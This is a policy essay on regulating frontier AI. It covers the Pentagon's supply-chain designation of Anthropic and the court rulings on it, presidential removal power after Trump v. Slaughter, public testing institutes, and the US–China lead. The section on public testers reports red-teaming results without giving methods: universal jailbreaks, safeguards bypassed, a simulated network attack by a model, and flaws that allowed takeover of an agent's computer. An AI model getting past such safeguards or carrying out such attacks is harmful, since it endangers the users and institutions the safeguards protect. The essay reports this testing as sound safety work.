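Stigler's theory applies most easily when an industry agrees on what it wants, as the established airlines did about new competitors. AI developers disagree, and each camp has an interest in exposing the favours the other gets from government. Capture can also end, as it did when Congress opened the airline market in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers. But hospitals and their patients have no super PAC for AI policy, so the two camps of developers and investors could still reach a deal at the public's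 expense.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

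In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor remotely stop that use.

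On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

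The Pentagon made its formal designations in early March under two different statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it therefore had to bring two cases. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
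| Main ruling | 27 August: the government acted illegally | 25 September: the Pentagon acted lawfully, by two votes to one |
| Central reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | Weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military was using it, leaving the argument that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin also pointed out that, only days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

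The judges in Washington were much more deferential. In April they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

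On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Under the rulings then in force, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider ban was illegal.

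The Pentagon has a reasonable argument on the underlying issue. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the armed forces depend on. The consent argument for public authority supports Thayer, since voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but did not elect Amodei.

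That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for civilian work. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The dispute should worry supporters of AI regulation, because the government used its power to try to remove a developer's safety limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the four-page memorandum, now sits on the task force that oversees the White House accord.

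### A regulator whom the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served for seven years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

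The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. They overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's members from such dismissal.

The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it issues rules for private companies, judges cases against them or sues them in the government's name. An agency that could block AI models would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which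 a new AI agency would not share.

Gadinis infers that under every proposal for a federal AI regulator, the president could fire the official in charge. This is very probably right, although the justices left some cases open. An agency head who wanted to keep the job would hesitate to approve a model from a company the president had called "radical left", as Trump called Anthropic, or to block one from the president's friends.

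The majority saw presidential control as a form of accountability, because officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people. This is a fair objection to letting experts decide without political supervision. But voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and they would rarely learn why an agency had approved one model and delayed another. Favouritism would be hard to rule out. In 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. There is no evidence that the gift bought OpenAI a favour, but its rivals would have reason to wonder whether it had.

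One remedy is to limit the agency to named risks, as Anthropic proposes. But the supply-chain statutes also had a defined purpose, and judges still disagreed about whether it covered Anthropic. The most useful limits are those that outsiders can test. An agency that must show that a model can break into a replica of a hospital's network would find it harder to act on a pretext than one that only has to say it distrusts the company.

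Judicial review is another safeguard, but the Pentagon case shows that it can be slow and uncertain. Judge Lin suspended one designation within four weeks, then took another five months to reach a final decision. The appeals court left the other designation in force throughout. A model can lose much of its commercial advantage in that time. Congress could require the agency to prove its case to a judge within 30 days or let the release go ahead.

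Courts help less when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. If a president told the agency to ignore the hospital model, the hospital probably could not force the agency to act.

Evaluators outside government could make both kinds of abuse harder to hide. If they recorded their results before officials saw them, a judge would have more to examine than a four-page memorandum. This is one attraction of the private regulators that Gadinis and others propose, although a president might still influence who gets a licence to evaluate.

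The Congressional Research Service suggests changes to the agency itself. Congress could require a supermajority vote on a commission with members from both parties, or it could require a quorum, which the Senate could deny the commission by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. These rules would make it harder for a president to direct the agency, but also harder for the agency to act; without a quorum, for example, the commission could not stop the hospital model.

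*Trump v. Slaughter* also does not apply to state or foreign officials. The president cannot fire California's attorney general, the head of New York's new AI office or a European commissioner. Anyone who fears presidential abuse therefore has a reason to oppose federal preemption of the state laws, even if a single national standard would be simpler.

### Whether public testers are good enough

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-resourced public tester. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million). That is not much more than AI super PACs spent on this year's congressional races, and less than the roughly $122 million Anthropic took in each day over the first nine months of 2026. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress set aside $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, enough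 to hire ten engineers for a year at the $1 million Thomas gives as the going rate.

The British institute can pay more than most of the civil service, but it has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is only about a fifth of Thomas's figure. Both institutes also depend on developers' goodwill to test models before release, because the testing agreements are voluntary.

Even so, the British institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It also found improvement. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. That result is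 directly relevant to the hospital case, although nobody was defending the simulated network.

CAISI has also had successes. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could take over the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Public testers evidently do not need to match a developer's workforce to be useful, because they have to find only one weakness while the developer has to prevent them all. But these institutes were advising companies that had invited them in. An agency that blocked a release would have to defend its findings against the company's lawyers, possibly while testing several other models. It would also have to decide whether a successful attack in a simulation showed that the real danger was too great.

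Money would be the easiest shortage to fix. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $44 million a year from Anthropic alone, half the British institute's budget. Nuclear plant operators already cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs through compulsory fees. Congress also lets several financial regulators pay staff more than the normal civil service scale, though far less than $1 million. Testers would still need a law guaranteeing them access to models, because developers could otherwise refuse to provide them.

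### A month's delay and the American lead

According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg argues in his essay *The Future Is for Everyone* that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Someone with no concern for Meta's profits could make the same argument. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the country that held it might gain a lasting military advantage. People who fear what the Chinese government would do with that advantage could reasonably accept some risk at home to keep China from gaining it.

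The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On those figures, a month's delay would use up a seventh of the average lead and a quarter of the smallest, while a year's delay could erase the lead.

Other measures make the lead look smaller. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on a popular ranking in which users vote for the better chatbot. The gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But users' votes are a poor guide to whether a model can do research or attack a network, and neither estimate covers models that companies have not released.

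What the government delays also matters. If a regulator holds back every release by a month but lets research continue, each model reaches the public a month late and the delay does not grow. Holding back a model may even slow Chinese rivals, who cannot train on its outputs until they have access to it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities this way.

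Zuckerberg's objection applies more strongly to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build its successors, because the wait would apply to each major advance. If all other progress stopped during each wait, three waits of 60 days would use up six months of the lead. But other work would continue, which helps explain why Lifland forecasts only a short delay.

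Supporters of regulation also answer that China has its own rules and is drafting more. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many public-facing generative AI services before launch. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Chinese developers therefore face a form of release approval that American developers do not.

This answer is only partly reassuring. The Chinese assessments focus on political content and social stability, so a model could pass and still help someone attack a hospital. The government could also exempt a company it wanted to speed up. If a Chinese developer then published a similar model for anyone to download, an American delay would have protected the hospital for only a few months. Those months could still be valuable if the hospital used them to repair its network.

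Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow the use of AI to improve AI. It would be modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Each side could count the other's missile silos from satellites. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to observe, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or some new way to monitor chips.

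### Refusing the power or limiting it

Hegseth punished Anthropic without an AI regulator. He used procurement law and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and the administration also had export controls. If Congress created no agency, presidents would keep these powers and could still use them with few fixed tests or deadlines. The danger of political abuse is therefore a reason for Congress to limit officials' discretion over releases by law, and to be careful about giving them new powers.

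The three-month delay example shows why the limits matter. Delaying the risky model raised society's expected gain from $7 billion to $8 billion. If an official imposed the same delay on a harmless model, to punish its developer or because of a bad test, society would lose $3 billion of earnings and user benefits and gain nothing. One unjustified delay would cancel the gains from three justified ones. If a judge could end the unjustified delay after a month, it would cost about $1 billion and cancel the gain from only one justified delay. An outright ban on a harmless model would cost all $12 billion.

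These figures are a reason to let an agency order short delays on its own authority but require it to prove its case to a judge before extending them. They are also a reason to spend more on testers, because an honest mistake does as much harm as an abuse. An exemption for small companies would answer much of Sacks's objection, but Zuckerberg's would still be an argument against long or repeated delays.

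No such design would protect the hospital from a president who wanted the model released. The agency's head could find the evidence insufficient, and a court would be unlikely to intervene. The hospital would then depend on independent evaluators to publish their findings, and on state or European officials to use whatever powers they had.
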